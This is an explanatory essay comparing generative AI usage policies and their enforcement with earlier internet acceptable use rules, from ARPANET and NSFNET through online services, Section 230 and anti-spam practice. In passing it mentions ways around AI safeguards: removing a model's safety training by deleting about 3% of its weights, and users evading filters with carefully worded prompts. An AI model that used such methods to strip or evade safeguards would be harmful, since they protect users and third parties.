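# Generative AI usage policies since 2019, compared with earlier internet acceptable use rules

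## What a usage policy is and how a provider enforces it

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy (AUP), is a binding document in which a service provider states what users may not do with the service. Schools, employers, public libraries, internet service providers and social media companies wrote such policies for computers and networks long before anyone sold access to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code on request. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now publish their own, as do most of their large competitors. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits real-money gambling, academic cheating and weapons development, among other things, and users who break the rules may lose their access.

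### How a list of prohibitions becomes binding

A list of forbidden uses on a web page is not legally binding by itself. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own products. Some developers gave their policies legal force by including the restrictions in their terms of service or referring to them there. Others put the restrictions in the model's license.

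Terms of service work as a contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses the company's consumer services agrees to the terms. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they examined. US courts generally treat such terms as contracts, though it matters how the user agreed. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe three arrangements that a US appeals court distinguished in 2025. With "clickwrap", the user must click to accept the terms, and courts enforce them. With "browsewrap", the terms are only posted on the site, and the court would not enforce them. "Sign-in-wrap", a notice beside the log-in button that use is subject to terms, falls between the two, and ChatGPT relied on it at the time.

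Most providers in Newman and Sawicki's sample reserved the right to change the contract's terms at any time and gave users no such right. Few users would notice a change, since Newman and Sawicki cite a 2014 study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to read the terms. In practice, the large developers do give some notice. For example, Anthropic announced a revision on 15 August 2025 in its *Usage policy update* (2025) and applied it a month later.

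### Model cards and model behavior policies

Developers publish two other kinds of document that are easily mistaken for usage policies. One is the model card, which accompanies a model at release and lists its intended and out-of-scope uses. It is not a contract. Microsoft's card for Phi-2, a small language model, listed putting the model into production without evaluating it as out of scope. But Microsoft released the model under the MIT license, which has no such restriction, so a company that ignored the card did not breach the license. Klyman notes that licenses and terms of service generally do not refer to model cards.

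Unlike a usage policy, which governs the user's conduct, a model behavior policy governs the model's responses. Developers implement it by training the model to be more likely to refuse certain requests, or by using a separate filter to check requests and answers. The two policies only partly overlap. Many developers train their models to be polite but let users ask for rude text. Several developers prohibited unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice, but the models gave such advice when Henderson and Lemley asked for it. Whether a model answers a request is therefore poor evidence of whether the usage policy allows it. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, includes a warning to users that a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation.

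### Five kinds of rule

Usage policies mix rules that have little in common. Five kinds of rule recur, and each has a counterpart in older internet rules.

- An access rule governs who may use a service, for example by country, age, identity or approval. Anthropic forbids users to provide access in violation of its list of supported regions. Facebook at its start in 2004 admitted only Harvard students.
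- A purpose rule governs what activity the service may support. Anthropic forbids the use of its models to design weapons; the US government's early research network was for research and education only.
- A content rule governs the material that users send or generate. Anthropic does not allow sexually explicit output, and Facebook bans most nudity.
- A sharing rule governs how people publish, label or distribute what a model produced. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, forbade customers to post its models' text automatically to any public site where more than 100 people might see it, as Klyman reports in a shorter online version of *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. The nearest internet equivalent covers what people upload: YouTube requires creators to disclose paid promotion.
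- A resale and competition rule protects the provider's business. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, a practice known as distillation when one model learns from another's answers. Home broadband companies commonly forbid customers to resell the connection.

These types of rule overlap. A ban on political campaigning is a purpose rule, but a provider must look at content to enforce it, since a campaign leaflet and a civics essay may begin with nearly the same request. Some restrictions also fall outside what a developer would call a usage policy. Alibaba Cloud released its Qwen-VL model without a list of prohibited uses, but its license restricted companies with more than 100 million users. This access rule mattered more to a handful of very large firms than any list of harmful content would have.

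### Approval first, or monitoring afterwards

A provider can enforce any of these rules through prior approval or through monitoring after launch. Under prior approval, the provider must agree before a use begins. Apple reviews each app before listing it in the App Store, and OpenAI today requires prior approval for police, intelligence and national-security customers, and for businesses that resell direct access to its models. Under monitoring after launch, use begins freely and the provider looks for violations later. Social platforms handle most posts this way, and OpenAI ordinarily does the same with applications built on its models. Since November 2022 it has not required developers to register their applications, and has relied on a mix of automated and manual checks.

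Approval makes honest users wait and sometimes turns them away, while monitoring lets some harm happen before the provider notices and requires the provider to examine traffic that may be confidential. Providers can also combine the two. Anthropic, for example, lets customers start without review but blocks some requests about computer security and the life sciences as they arrive. A customer with a legitimate need can apply to a verification program for adjusted safeguards.

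### Stricter in what respect?

A provider can tighten one kind of rule while it loosens another, or drop a check while it adds prohibitions. In an early example, recorded in the changelog at the foot of its policy, OpenAI stopped requiring registration on 9 November 2022. Three months later it merged its separate policies on use cases and content, and gave more specific guidance on what it disallowed in industries it considered high-risk. Enforcement was now looser, because a developer in one of those industries could launch without asking anyone, but the rules on what the technology could be used for were more detailed and possibly stricter.

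Over longer periods, a provider's policy can also loosen in one area while tightening in another. Klyman writes that in January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, which loosened a purpose rule. The revision OpenAI announced in October 2026 gave far more detail on competition. Its ban on helping to train a rival model now explicitly covers labels, scores, corrections and the selection of training data, even where the customer does not train the rival itself. A policy's length doesn't show how much it prohibits, either. Klyman counted between 6 and 69 prohibited uses per policy, but all 30 developers also banned illegal content in general, so even a short policy can prohibit many uses.

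The public text may not be the whole agreement. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. A provider can therefore permit more or less under contracts that outsiders never see, without changing its published rules.

### Who runs the model

A provider's options for responding to a violation depend mainly on whose computers run the model. With a hosted service, every request goes to machines controlled by the provider or its cloud partner, whether it comes from a chat page or through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. The provider can read or automatically classify the traffic, connect it to an account and act on it. Anthropic lists responses ranging from a warning, through slower or limited service, to suspension and termination.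 In early 2024, a political action committee supporting US presidential candidate Dean Phillips used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that imitated him, and OpenAI banned the account of the developer responsible.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware with fairly simple software. The developer then receives no requests, has no account to close and cannot take back the weights. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of the first version of Llama, its family of language models, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Training a model to refuse certain requests does not solve this problem, because anyone who has the weights can alter them. In one experiment that Henderson and Lemley cite, researchers removed a model's safety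 training by deleting about 3% of its weights.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can suspend customers under its own policy. But Klyman found little evidence that these companies enforce the policies of the models' developers, and a host with dozens of models would have to apply dozens of different policies. Developers that host their own models have more power to enforce their policies than open-weight developers do, but users get around safeguards with carefully worded prompts, and outsiders can seldom tell how much enforcement takes place. In a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies.

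### Whether a model license would hold up in court

The developer of an open-weight model has no account to suspend, so it can enforce a usage policy only through the law. Many such developers have not reserved any right to object to how their models are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models have permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licenses cannot include a usage policy because the accepted definition of open source forbids discrimination between fields of use. Another 17.8% have custom licenses with use restrictions. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advises businesses that custom terms are becoming more common and can impose duties well beyond attribution.

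For that restricted minority, it is doubtful that copyright law can enforce the license. An ordinary software license permits copying on certain conditions, and a user who breaks such a condition infringes the author's copyright and can be sued. This requires a copyright to infringe, and Henderson and Lemley think that model weights probably do not have one under US law. Copyright protects human authorship, but an automated training process sets the individual numbers in a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are purely functional.

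Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a string of numbers no human typed. They argue that a compiler translates source code a person wrote, whereas weights have no such original. A developer might claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it rarely owns that data, and the argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies, claiming that models contain copies of their work. The software that runs the weights is probably protected, but it is easy to replace.

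The remaining means of enforcement is a contract, which binds only the people who agree to it. People accept terms when they download a model from Meta's official page, but someone who gets a re-uploaded copy elsewhere may not have agreed to any. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses from the main public repository of models into software projects and found that 35.5% of the transitions dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms.

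Even between the original parties, federal copyright law may override a contract claim that amounts to a private copyright in material nobody owns, and US appeals courts disagree about when it does. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models, including those of hosted services, to be the most likely to be overridden, because they restrict copying and competition directly. A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to survive, since it protects an interest other than control over copies. All of this was untested when they wrote in 2025, and they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse.

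Open-weight licenses may still have some effect. Klyman argues that companies will mostly comply because their lawyers dislike the risk, and that most individuals don't want to generate the prohibited material anyway. That seems right, but it means the licenses mostly influence the users who were least likely to cause trouble.

### Tight, then loose, then tight again?

Liberalizing a usage policy means permitting more or dropping a check, and re-tightening it means later permitting less or adding a check. OpenAI's changelog appears to show liberalization followed by re-tightening. Its policy set detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021, stopped requiring registration in November 2022, and in October 2026 included approval requirements for national-security customers and model resellers. It is unclear whether other developers followed the same course, or whether all five kinds of rule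 moved together. If access rules tightened while content rules relaxed, "tight, loose, tight" would describe only part of the record.

By 2019, the internet had already moved from government networks reserved for research to commercial providers and then to social platforms with billions of users. Someone who knew that history might have predicted how AI policies would develop, or might have been misled, because an AI company's own model produces the text, whereas a network operator carries what other people wrote.

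## Government research networks, from research-only use to commercial traffic, 1970s to 1995

### ARPANET and official business

ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began in 1969 as an experiment by the US Defense Department's research agency. It linked computers at military sites, universities and contractors. The Defense Communications Agency took over operation of the network in 1975. Its *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1978) restricted use to official US government business and work in support of it. A company or university needed a government sponsor and prior approval to join. The sponsor had to explain how the connection would serve the government, supply a contract number and show that no adequate commercial service was available.

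The agency had less control once a member had joined. The network had no log-in of its own, so the agency relied on sponsors to decide who got accounts on their computers and to remove people who no longer needed accounts.

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), tested the rule, apparently without meaning to. He and a colleague took the West Coast addresses from the printed ARPANET directory and emailed hundreds of people an invitation to see DEC's new computers. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and some replies. Major Raymond Czahor, who headed the agency's ARPANET branch, called the message a "flagrant violation" and asked sponsors to explain the policy to their users. The agency also complained to Thuerk's boss.

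The replies suggest that plenty of other unofficial mail went unpunished. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, mentioned receiving birth announcements and defended using the network for job offers. Mark Crispin at Stanford opposed advertising but would have welcomed product news from DEC that was more technical and less of a sales pitch, and he wondered where to draw the line. Jake Feinler, who forwarded the official reprimand, thought advertising was unfair because most companies could not use ARPANET to reach the same select market. These were a few users on one mailing list, but they took for granted that people sent personal messages over a network reserved for government business.

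### The NSFNET backbone and its first rules

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, began paying for a successor network, NSFNET, in 1985. Its three levels were campus networks run by universities, regional networks that connected the campuses, and a national backbone that connected the regions. Merit, a nonprofit network organization in Michigan, operated the backbone under an agreement with NSF, while IBM and the telephone company MCI contributed technology. Regional networks paid nothing to use the backbone, provided that their traffic met NSF's acceptable use policy.

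The backbone needed a usage policy mainly because it carried traffic for free. Around 1990, it cost about $10 million a year to run, of which NSF paid less than $3 million and its partners paid the rest. Traffic was growing by at least 15% a month, and congestion had already driven users away once, before an upgrade in 1988. If businesses could send anything over the backbone, they would use up capacity meant for researchers and get a free service that private carriers had to charge for.

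The policy went through several versions. Under the 1988 draft, the backbone was for "scientific research and other scholarly activities", according to Kahin and McConnell's *Toward a Public Metanetwork* (1992). An interim policy of June 1990 changed the purpose to research and education in and among US academic institutions. The copy dated 3 July (NSF 1990) described commercial activity by for-profit institutions as "generally not acceptable" unless it directly supported an approved use. Even research at a for-profit company might not qualify, and NSF's project office would review such cases individually.

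A fuller policy followed in February 1992. Partan (1992), an engineer at the commercial carrier UUNET, converted it to plain text and posted it to a mailing list about commercializing the internet. The June 1992 version is nearly identical.

### The June 1992 policy, clause by clause

The policy NSF (1992) issued in June has eleven clauses. Under the general principle in clause 1, the backbone supports open research and education in and among US research and teaching institutions. Companies' research arms may also use it when engaged in open scholarly communication and research. Any other use is unacceptable, so the policy is a list of what users may do. AI usage policies mostly list what users may not do and allow the rest.

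Clauses 2 to 6 describe the ordinary work of researchers and teachers. Clause 2 allows them to communicate with foreign colleagues, as long as the foreign network gives US researchers access in return. Clause 3 covers professional development, keeping up with a field, and debating its issues. Clause 4 covers work for scholarly societies, university associations, government advisory bodies and standards groups, if it relates to the user's own research or teaching. Clause 5 allows users to apply for and administer research and teaching grants, but not to do other fundraising or public relations. Clause 6 covers any other administrative activity that directly supports research or instruction.

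Clause 7 permits announcements of new products or services for research or instruction, "but not advertising of any kind". Clause 8 permits traffic from the networks of other agencies in the Federal Networking Council, which coordinated federal networks, if the traffic meets the originating agency's own policy. Clause 9 permits communication incidental to an acceptable use, unless it is illegal or specifically unacceptable.

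Clause 10 prohibits for-profit activity unless an earlier clause covers it. Clause 11 prohibits "extensive" use for private or personal business, which does not rule out an occasional personal message. In the closing paragraph, NSF limits the policy to the backbone, expects connecting networks to write their own policies, and assigns questions of interpretation to its networking division.

Only clause 10 had changed since February. The earlier version also excluded use by for-profit institutions, unless another clause covered it, and gave examples of for-profit activity such as paid consulting and the sale of tickets to sports events. The June version dropped the exclusion and the examples. The practical difference was probably small, because clause 1 still held companies to open research, but clause 10 no longer mentioned the type of organization. Kahin and McConnell had already concluded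 in May that acceptability depended on the nature of the use rather than the status of the user.

### Three messages under the policy

Suppose a chemistry professor in Ohio emails a colleague in California about a joint experiment. Clause 1 allows the message. If the colleague works in France, clause 2 allows it, provided the French network gives US researchers access. A line at the end about dinner at the next conference is incidental, so clause 9 allows it. But if the professor uses the same account to run a consulting business, clause 10 forbids that mail, even though it comes from a university.

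Suppose a drug company's laboratory sends a large file of test results to a university. If the two are working on a study they intend to publish, clause 1 permits the transfer as open research by the research arm of a for-profit firm. If the laboratory sends the same file to the company's own factory to help it manufacture a drug, the transfer falls under clause 10 as a for-profit activity. The case is harder if the company wants to keep the results of a university study secret, because the research is no longer clearly open. The company could still argue that the transfer directly supports research under clause 6, and NSF's networking division would have to decide.

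Finally, a computer maker writes to university laboratories about a new workstation. Under clause 7, it may announce the machine and describe what it does, but adding a discount for orders placed this month turns the message into advertising. Clause 10 rules out offering the same machine to banks, however the message is worded. The DEC message of 1978 would have been a borderline case under these clauses, since it gave technical news about computers of interest to researchers but also invited them to a sales presentation.

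In the second example, the permitted transfer and the forbidden one could contain identical data and leave from the same computer. A router, which forwards traffic between networks, could read a transfer's destination but could not detect its purpose.

### How the rule reached users, and who decided doubtful cases

NSF did not dictate the policies of the regional networks, even those it funded, so a regional network could carry commercial traffic between its own members. The federal rule applied only to traffic that crossed the backbone, so a user's obligations depended partly on where a message was going. NEARnet's *Acceptable Use Policy* (1990), for a regional network in New England, warned users that other networks' rules might apply along the way and said that member organizations should tell their users about both NEARnet's policy and NSF's.

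Some networks asked members to agree to usage rules in writing. btw.media's *the acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule*, a secondary history, describes the paperwork that Idaho libraries signed to join the regional network Westnet. The libraries promised to make a "best effort" to follow NSF's interim policy and accepted that abuse could lead to disconnection. CICNet, a regional network with a broader membership, required outgoing traffic to meet the policies of every network it crossed or reached. These contracts extended NSF's rule to people who had no agreement with NSF. AI developers now rely on similar chains of contracts when other companies build products on their models.

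NSF was lenient in doubtful cases. Kahin and McConnell report that it "almost always approved" commercial uses proposed in support of research and education, but on an experimental basis, which gave businesses little assurance. It did not routinely inspect traffic. According to btw.media, NSF officials said at a House of Representatives hearing in March 1992 that they acted when abuses came to their attention, and they accepted the chairman's description of the arrangement as an honor system. In AI policy terms, NSF used prior approval for unusual cases and very light monitoring for everything else.

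### Commercial carriers and the dispute over ANS

At a Harvard workshop in March 1990, Stephen Wolff, who directed NSF's networking division, distinguished between commercialization and privatization. Commercialization meant letting commercial users and providers use the internet's facilities and services. Privatization meant ending the federal role in providing or subsidizing those services. NSF could do one without the other, either by admitting businesses to a backbone it still paid for or by ending its funding and leaving a private body to run a network for researchers only.

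The workshop also considered giving the subsidy to universities or researchers, who could then buy service from any carrier. Acceptable use would then lose most of its importance, because no one would be getting free carriage. Wolff also suggested the more limited step of banning email and newsgroups from the backbone so that private companies would carry them. That would have cut traffic by about 30%, but at the prevailing rate of growth, traffic would have returned to its earlier level in only two months.

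Private companies were already building alternatives. UUNET's AlterNet and Performance Systems International (PSI) had their own national backbones, and sent qualifying traffic over NSFNET and the rest over their own lines. In 1991 they and CERFnet, a Californian network, formed the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX), whose members accepted one another's traffic whatever its purpose. Its chairman, Mitchell Kapor, testified that by March 1992 CIX had seven members and connected more than 3,000 firms (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, *Management of NSF Network*, 1992).

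NSF had also let the operator of its own backbone carry commercial traffic. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), which took over the backbone service and ran it as part of its own private network. *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (Cook, 1994) quotes a September 1990 letter in which Wolff required commercial users to pay at least the full average cost of their connection and the traffic they added, and required ANS to spend the money on improving the network. In May 1991 ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary, CO+RE, to carry unrestricted commercial traffic. The same facilities then carried research traffic under NSF's policy and commercial traffic under ANS contracts.

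CIX members considered it unfair that ANS was the only company NSF had authorized to pass commercial traffic over the backbone to the regional networks, because the acceptable use policy therefore restricted ANS's competitors but not ANS. ANS declined to join CIX. CIX members exchanged traffic without paying one another, and ANS argued that this would not compensate it for its investment in a faster backbone.

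The dispute reached Congress at the March 1992 hearing. Kapor testified that no one agreed on how to apply the policy, and that this uncertainty kept publishers and database companies off the network. Email users, however, could do business "with impunity" because their messages were private. Eric Hood, president of an association of mostly nonprofit networks, compared the policy to having two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial, and asked Congress to remove the restrictions. Michael Roberts, representing universities, responded to the complaints about competition by saying that a federal agency had no duty to guarantee private firms a place in the market.

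The carriers had a strong case on access to the backbone, though the policy had also helped them, because fewer customers would have needed AlterNet or PSI if NSF had carried all traffic free of charge. The complaint about oversight also had some support. Cook, a persistent critic of the arrangement, asked NSF under the Freedom of Information Act for evidence that ANS was charging commercial users their full cost. NSF replied in January 1994 that it had no such documents, which shows poor record-keeping but does not prove that ANS broke the terms.

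### When NSFNET opened to commercial traffic

NSF's website once said that the policy "was altered to allow commercial traffic" in March 1991. Press (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, asked a mailing list of internet historians how this could be true when the June 1992 policy still restricted commercial use. The answer depends on whether the date refers to the policy's wording, NSF's practice, the law or the end of the backbone.

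The policy's wording does not support March 1991 as the date the backbone opened to commercial use. Kahin and McConnell give a single statement of purpose for the period from 1990 to February 1992, and the versions before and after it all limit the backbone to research and education. A year after the claimed opening, Hood was still asking Congress to lift a ban on commercial use.

Practice became more permissive around that time, and it had never been as strict as the written policy. Cerf (2015), one of the internet's designers, recalled in the same discussion that he had federal permission in 1988 to connect MCI's commercial email service, and did so in the summer of 1989. Curran (2015), who worked for a network provider at the time, recalled that before 1991, an obviously commercial organization that wanted to connect had to explain how its use supported research. Some months after the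 policy changed, he said, officials told the office that handled such inquiries to assume that a company's connection supported research, and providers stopped asking.

The month is uncertain because Curran was recalling events more than two decades later, and the slight change in wording that Curran identified as the cause dates from the interim policy of mid-1990. Curran also remembered that purely commercial networks were still not supposed to send traffic across NSFNET. "March 1991" is best read as the approximate point when NSF stopped checking who was connecting but kept its rule on the purpose of traffic. The liberalization came through enforcement, so a comparison of the policy texts alone would miss it.

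Congress changed the law in October 1992. At the March hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Rick Boucher, had questioned whether the law required an acceptable use policy at all. NSF pointed to its founding statute, which directed it to support computing "primarily for research and education in the sciences and engineering", but conceded that its policy might be stricter than necessary. Section 4 of the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992* removed most of the doubt. It authorized NSF to support researchers' access to networks with substantial other uses, if those uses would tend to increase the networks' capacity to support research and education. Shah (2002), in *AUP (Acceptable Use Policy)*, credits this legislation with leading NSF to allow commercial use, although the act did not order NSF to admit businesses or rewrite the policy itself.

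In 1993 NSF invited proposals for a new design in which commercial networks would carry general traffic and meet at exchange points, and in April 1995 it shut down the old backbone. This was privatization in Wolff's sense, and it completed the commercialization that lenient practice had begun. The purpose rule had protected a public subsidy, so it was no longer justified once carriers could sell the same service without one. Rules to prevent harm would still have been needed, and the commercial carriers that replaced NSFNET kept or wrote rules against spam and other abuse.

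## Internet service providers and online services write their own rules, 1990 to 2005

By the time NSF closed its research-only backbone in April 1995, several million people belonged to commercial online services, which offered email, news, shopping and discussion boards to home computer users over telephone lines. Each company wrote its own rules, and some controlled what members could post more closely than others.

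### Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online

Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears that opened in 1988, exercised the most control. Gaffin reported in *Prodigy* (1991) that several dozen editors read every message before it appeared on the public boards, delaying some by up to 40 hours. The user agreement allowed the company to refuse anything it considered harmful to other members or to its own business interests. Dog owners could not use the word "bitch", and coin collectors could not post lists of items to swap, because Prodigy counted swapping as commercial activity. A spokesman compared the service to a family newspaper and pointed out that children could read every board.

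Prodigy had to approve each message before it appeared, and some customers disliked this. *Even commercial service providers engage in censorship* (Goodfellow, 1990) is a mailing list post that forwards a news story about the dispute. In the story, the marketing director of GEnie, a rival service, said that GEnie rarely deleted messages and had picked up several thousand unhappy Prodigy users.

Prodigy's screening also helped to create heavy email traffic, because the editors did not read private email and members moved their discussions there. One collector, Herb Rothman, built up a weekly newsletter with 1,500 readers after editors kept rejecting his posts. Prodigy said that 20% of its users were sending 90% of the email, which was costing it millions of dollars in equipment and staff. To limit the traffic, it announced in September 1990 a charge of 25 cents for each message above 30 a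 month. When members organized a protest by email, Prodigy closed the leaders' accounts and banned automatic mailing programs.

CompuServe was less restrictive in practice, but its *Member Agreement* (1996) prohibited "offensive or inappropriate" content and let the company remove any material at its sole discretion. New members had to be at least 18 and click "Agree" before joining, and they were responsible for supervising any children who used the account.

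America Online (AOL) became the largest of the three, with about 6.2 million members in June 1996 according to its *Form 10-K* (1996). It showed its rules to new customers less prominently than CompuServe did. In a complaint about AOL's trial offers, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (1998), noted that people could read the terms of service and "Rules of the Road" after they had finished registering.

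AOL relied on monitoring after launch. Its volunteers hosted chat rooms, watched message boards and enforced the terms of service, according to *Documentation of AOL in mid-1990s*, a mailing-list discussion. Paid staff handled complaints. In The Village Voice's *Terms of Service*, a former employee describes how, from 1997, four people at a call center in New Mexico reviewed screen names and profiles that other members had reported. Their trainer told them never to use their own judgment about vulgarity, but they could not apply the rules without it, because the same word could be obscene in one profile and refer to a cat in another. Colleagues often reinstated accounts the four had canceled, unless the violation was severe.

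### Two libel cases make moderation a legal risk

US libel law held a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for a defamatory letter it printed, but held a distributor, such as a bookshop or newsstand, responsible for what it sold only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

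In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a federal district court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor. The dispute concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that had called a competitor a "start-up scam". CompuServe carried it in the Journalism Forum, one of its more than 150 forums. An outside contractor managed the forum, and a separate firm wrote the newsletter and uploaded it straight to subscribers, so CompuServe had no chance to read an issue first. CompuServe also said it had received no complaints. The court concluded that the company had no more editorial control than a library or newsstand, and dismissed the claims.

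CompuServe delegated moderation to a contractor, which had agreed to "review, create, delete, edit" the forum's contents under standards that CompuServe set. Broadband Breakfast's *A Short History of Online Free Speech, Part I*, states that CompuServe did no content moderation at all, but the contractor's agreement suggests otherwise. Not moderating the forum directly helped CompuServe in court. Godwin, a lawyer who welcomed the ruling, cautioned that courts elsewhere did not have to follow it.

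Prodigy lost on the same question four years later. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, of "major criminal fraud". In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. The court relied on Prodigy's content guidelines, its software for screening offensive words, and its "Board Leaders", who enforced the guidelines and could delete posts. Prodigy had argued that it stopped manually reviewing every message long before the accusation appeared, and that it could not have reviewed 60,000 messages a day. The court was not persuaded, partly because Prodigy had produced no documents about the change.

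The judge agreed with the *Cubby* decision and thought that most bulletin boards should count as distributors, but considered Prodigy different because it had made a "conscious choice" to edit. The judge also dismissed the worry that other services would stop moderating to avoid liability, reasoning that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

The ruling settled only Prodigy's status and its responsibility for the Board Leader, not whether the accusation was false or what Prodigy owed. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), Stratton dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's effort to have the ruling overturned. Even so, any company comparing the two cases could see that deleting some bad posts might make it liable for the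 ones it missed.

### Section 230 removes the risk

Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which became law in February 1996. Under Section 230, courts may not treat a provider as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. It also protects providers from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so providers still had legal reasons to ban pirated software and images of child abuse.

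Suppose a member of an online service falsely accuses a broker of fraud on one of its boards. The service deletes obscenity from the board but doesn't notice the accusation. Under *Stratton*, the broker could sue the service as if it had printed the accusation itself. If the service deleted nothing, the *Cubby* standard would probably protect it. Under Section 230, the broker can sue the member but not the service, whether or not the service moderates its boards. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court extended this protection to posts that the provider had been told about.

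The same act also made it a crime to expose minors to "patently offensive" material online, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 and two years in prison. Donna Rice Hughes' *AOL com Book Excerpt* (2025), which reproduces a history of AOL, describes how hard it would have been for the company to comply, with thousands of chat rooms, millions of postings and no clear definition of indecency. The Supreme Court struck down these indecency provisions in 1997 but left Section 230 in place. US providers could therefore moderate content but were mostly not required to.

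AOL continued to moderate. The former employee's account mentions a 2001 Florida ruling that AOL was not responsible for its customers' behavior. By then, the company had teams checking email, instant messages and members' web pages as well as profiles. The law no longer gave AOL much reason to do this, but AOL marketed itself to families, so it still had a commercial reason.

### Anti-spam rules spread from network to network

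In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a worldwide system of public message boards. Angry replies overloaded their provider's computers, and the provider closed their account. Gary Thuerk's 1978 advertisement for DEC's computers had broken a rule that reserved ARPANET for government business, but by 1994 many networks allowed commerce. The main objection now was that mass advertising cost the sender almost nothing, while every network that received it had to bear the cost of carrying and storing the copies.

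Under CompuServe's 1996 agreement, members could use email to conduct a legitimate business, but they could not send unsolicited advertising without approval or engage in "spamming". This email rule restricted a method of selling, whereas the older research networks had restricted commercial purposes.

A provider could close the account of a customer who sent spam, but it had no contract with spammers on other networks, so some providers went to court. Cyber Promotions, a bulk-mail company, claimed a First Amendment right to send email to AOL's members, and a federal court rejected the claim in 1996. The next year another court ordered the company to stop sending advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers.

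Other providers put pressure on the spammer's network. A small provider buys its internet connection from a larger "upstream" carrier, which can ban spam in the contract and require the provider to impose the same ban on its own customers. Cyber Promotions bought its connection from the carrier AGIS, which other networks criticized for hosting bulk mailers. AGIS cut the company off in September 1997, but a court ordered it to restore service for a few weeks because the contract required notice. AGIS would have been in a stronger position if the contract had explicitly banned spam and allowed immediate disconnection.

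Blocklists also put pressure on providers to ban spam. From 1997 the Mail Abuse Prevention System, a group founded by the engineers Paul Vixie and Dave Rand, kept a list of internet addresses that it associated with spam. Mail servers that used the list refused messages from any machine whose address was on it. A listing could cover many of a provider's addresses, so mail from its innocent customers might bounce too. To get off the list, the provider usually had to deal with the spammer. This gave even providers that were happy to take spammers' money a reason to ban spam. The weakness of the system was that a private group could in effect decide what a provider's policy had to contain, though it had no contract with the provider and no duty to hear an appeal.

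By 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, expected internet service providers to have a written usage policy. *Recommended Internet Service Provider Security Services and Procedures* (Killalea, 2000), also known as RFC 3013, recommends that every provider have an "Appropriate Use Policy" and make it part of the contract whenever it sells a connection. The policy should state as explicitly as possible what customers may and may not do, including the types of traffic they may send, and the sanctions for violations. The provider should also publish the policy, review it whenever the contract comes up for renewal, and tell customers about changes.

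Under RFC 3013, providers should stop outsiders from using their mail servers to hide the origin of bulk email, and should urge their customers to do the same. The RFC leaves most other prohibitions to each provider. It is only a recommendation and expressly does not dictate business practices. Killalea's *Security Expectations for ISPs* (November 1997), a draft from a few years earlier, already had a section on appropriate use. In *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*, Wu (2003) examined the contracts of 16 US broadband operators as they stood in 2002 and found that all of them banned spam and hacking.

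### Provider terms and free speech

All 16 operators also banned "offensive or immoral" uses, a much vaguer category than spam. "Advantage ISP" (Braman and Lynch, 2003) examined such limits on speech by comparing the terms of service and usage policies of about 30 internet service providers and similar companies as of spring 2002. Braman summarized the results in a mailing-list message, which Goldman (2003) reproduced and answered in *free speech via ISPs*. The terms differed little between providers, and almost all restricted speech in ways that would have been unconstitutionally broad if customers had not agreed to them by contract. Braman pointed out that people had always been able to sign away free speech rights, but that this used to affect only a few people who had alternatives. Now that providers' terms were so similar, customers could not avoid the restrictions by choosing another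 company.

Goldman, a law professor, disagreed in part. Customers had no constitutional right against their provider to give up, because the First Amendment binds only the government, and courts had confirmed in the two Cyber Promotions cases that private providers are not the government. In *ISPs, state action, and public forums*, Braman conceded that the terms were not illegal but argued that courts should treat providers as quasi-public forums because they had become the gateway to public debate. Braman also argued that the contracts could undermine protections for political speech, regardless of whom those protections legally bound.

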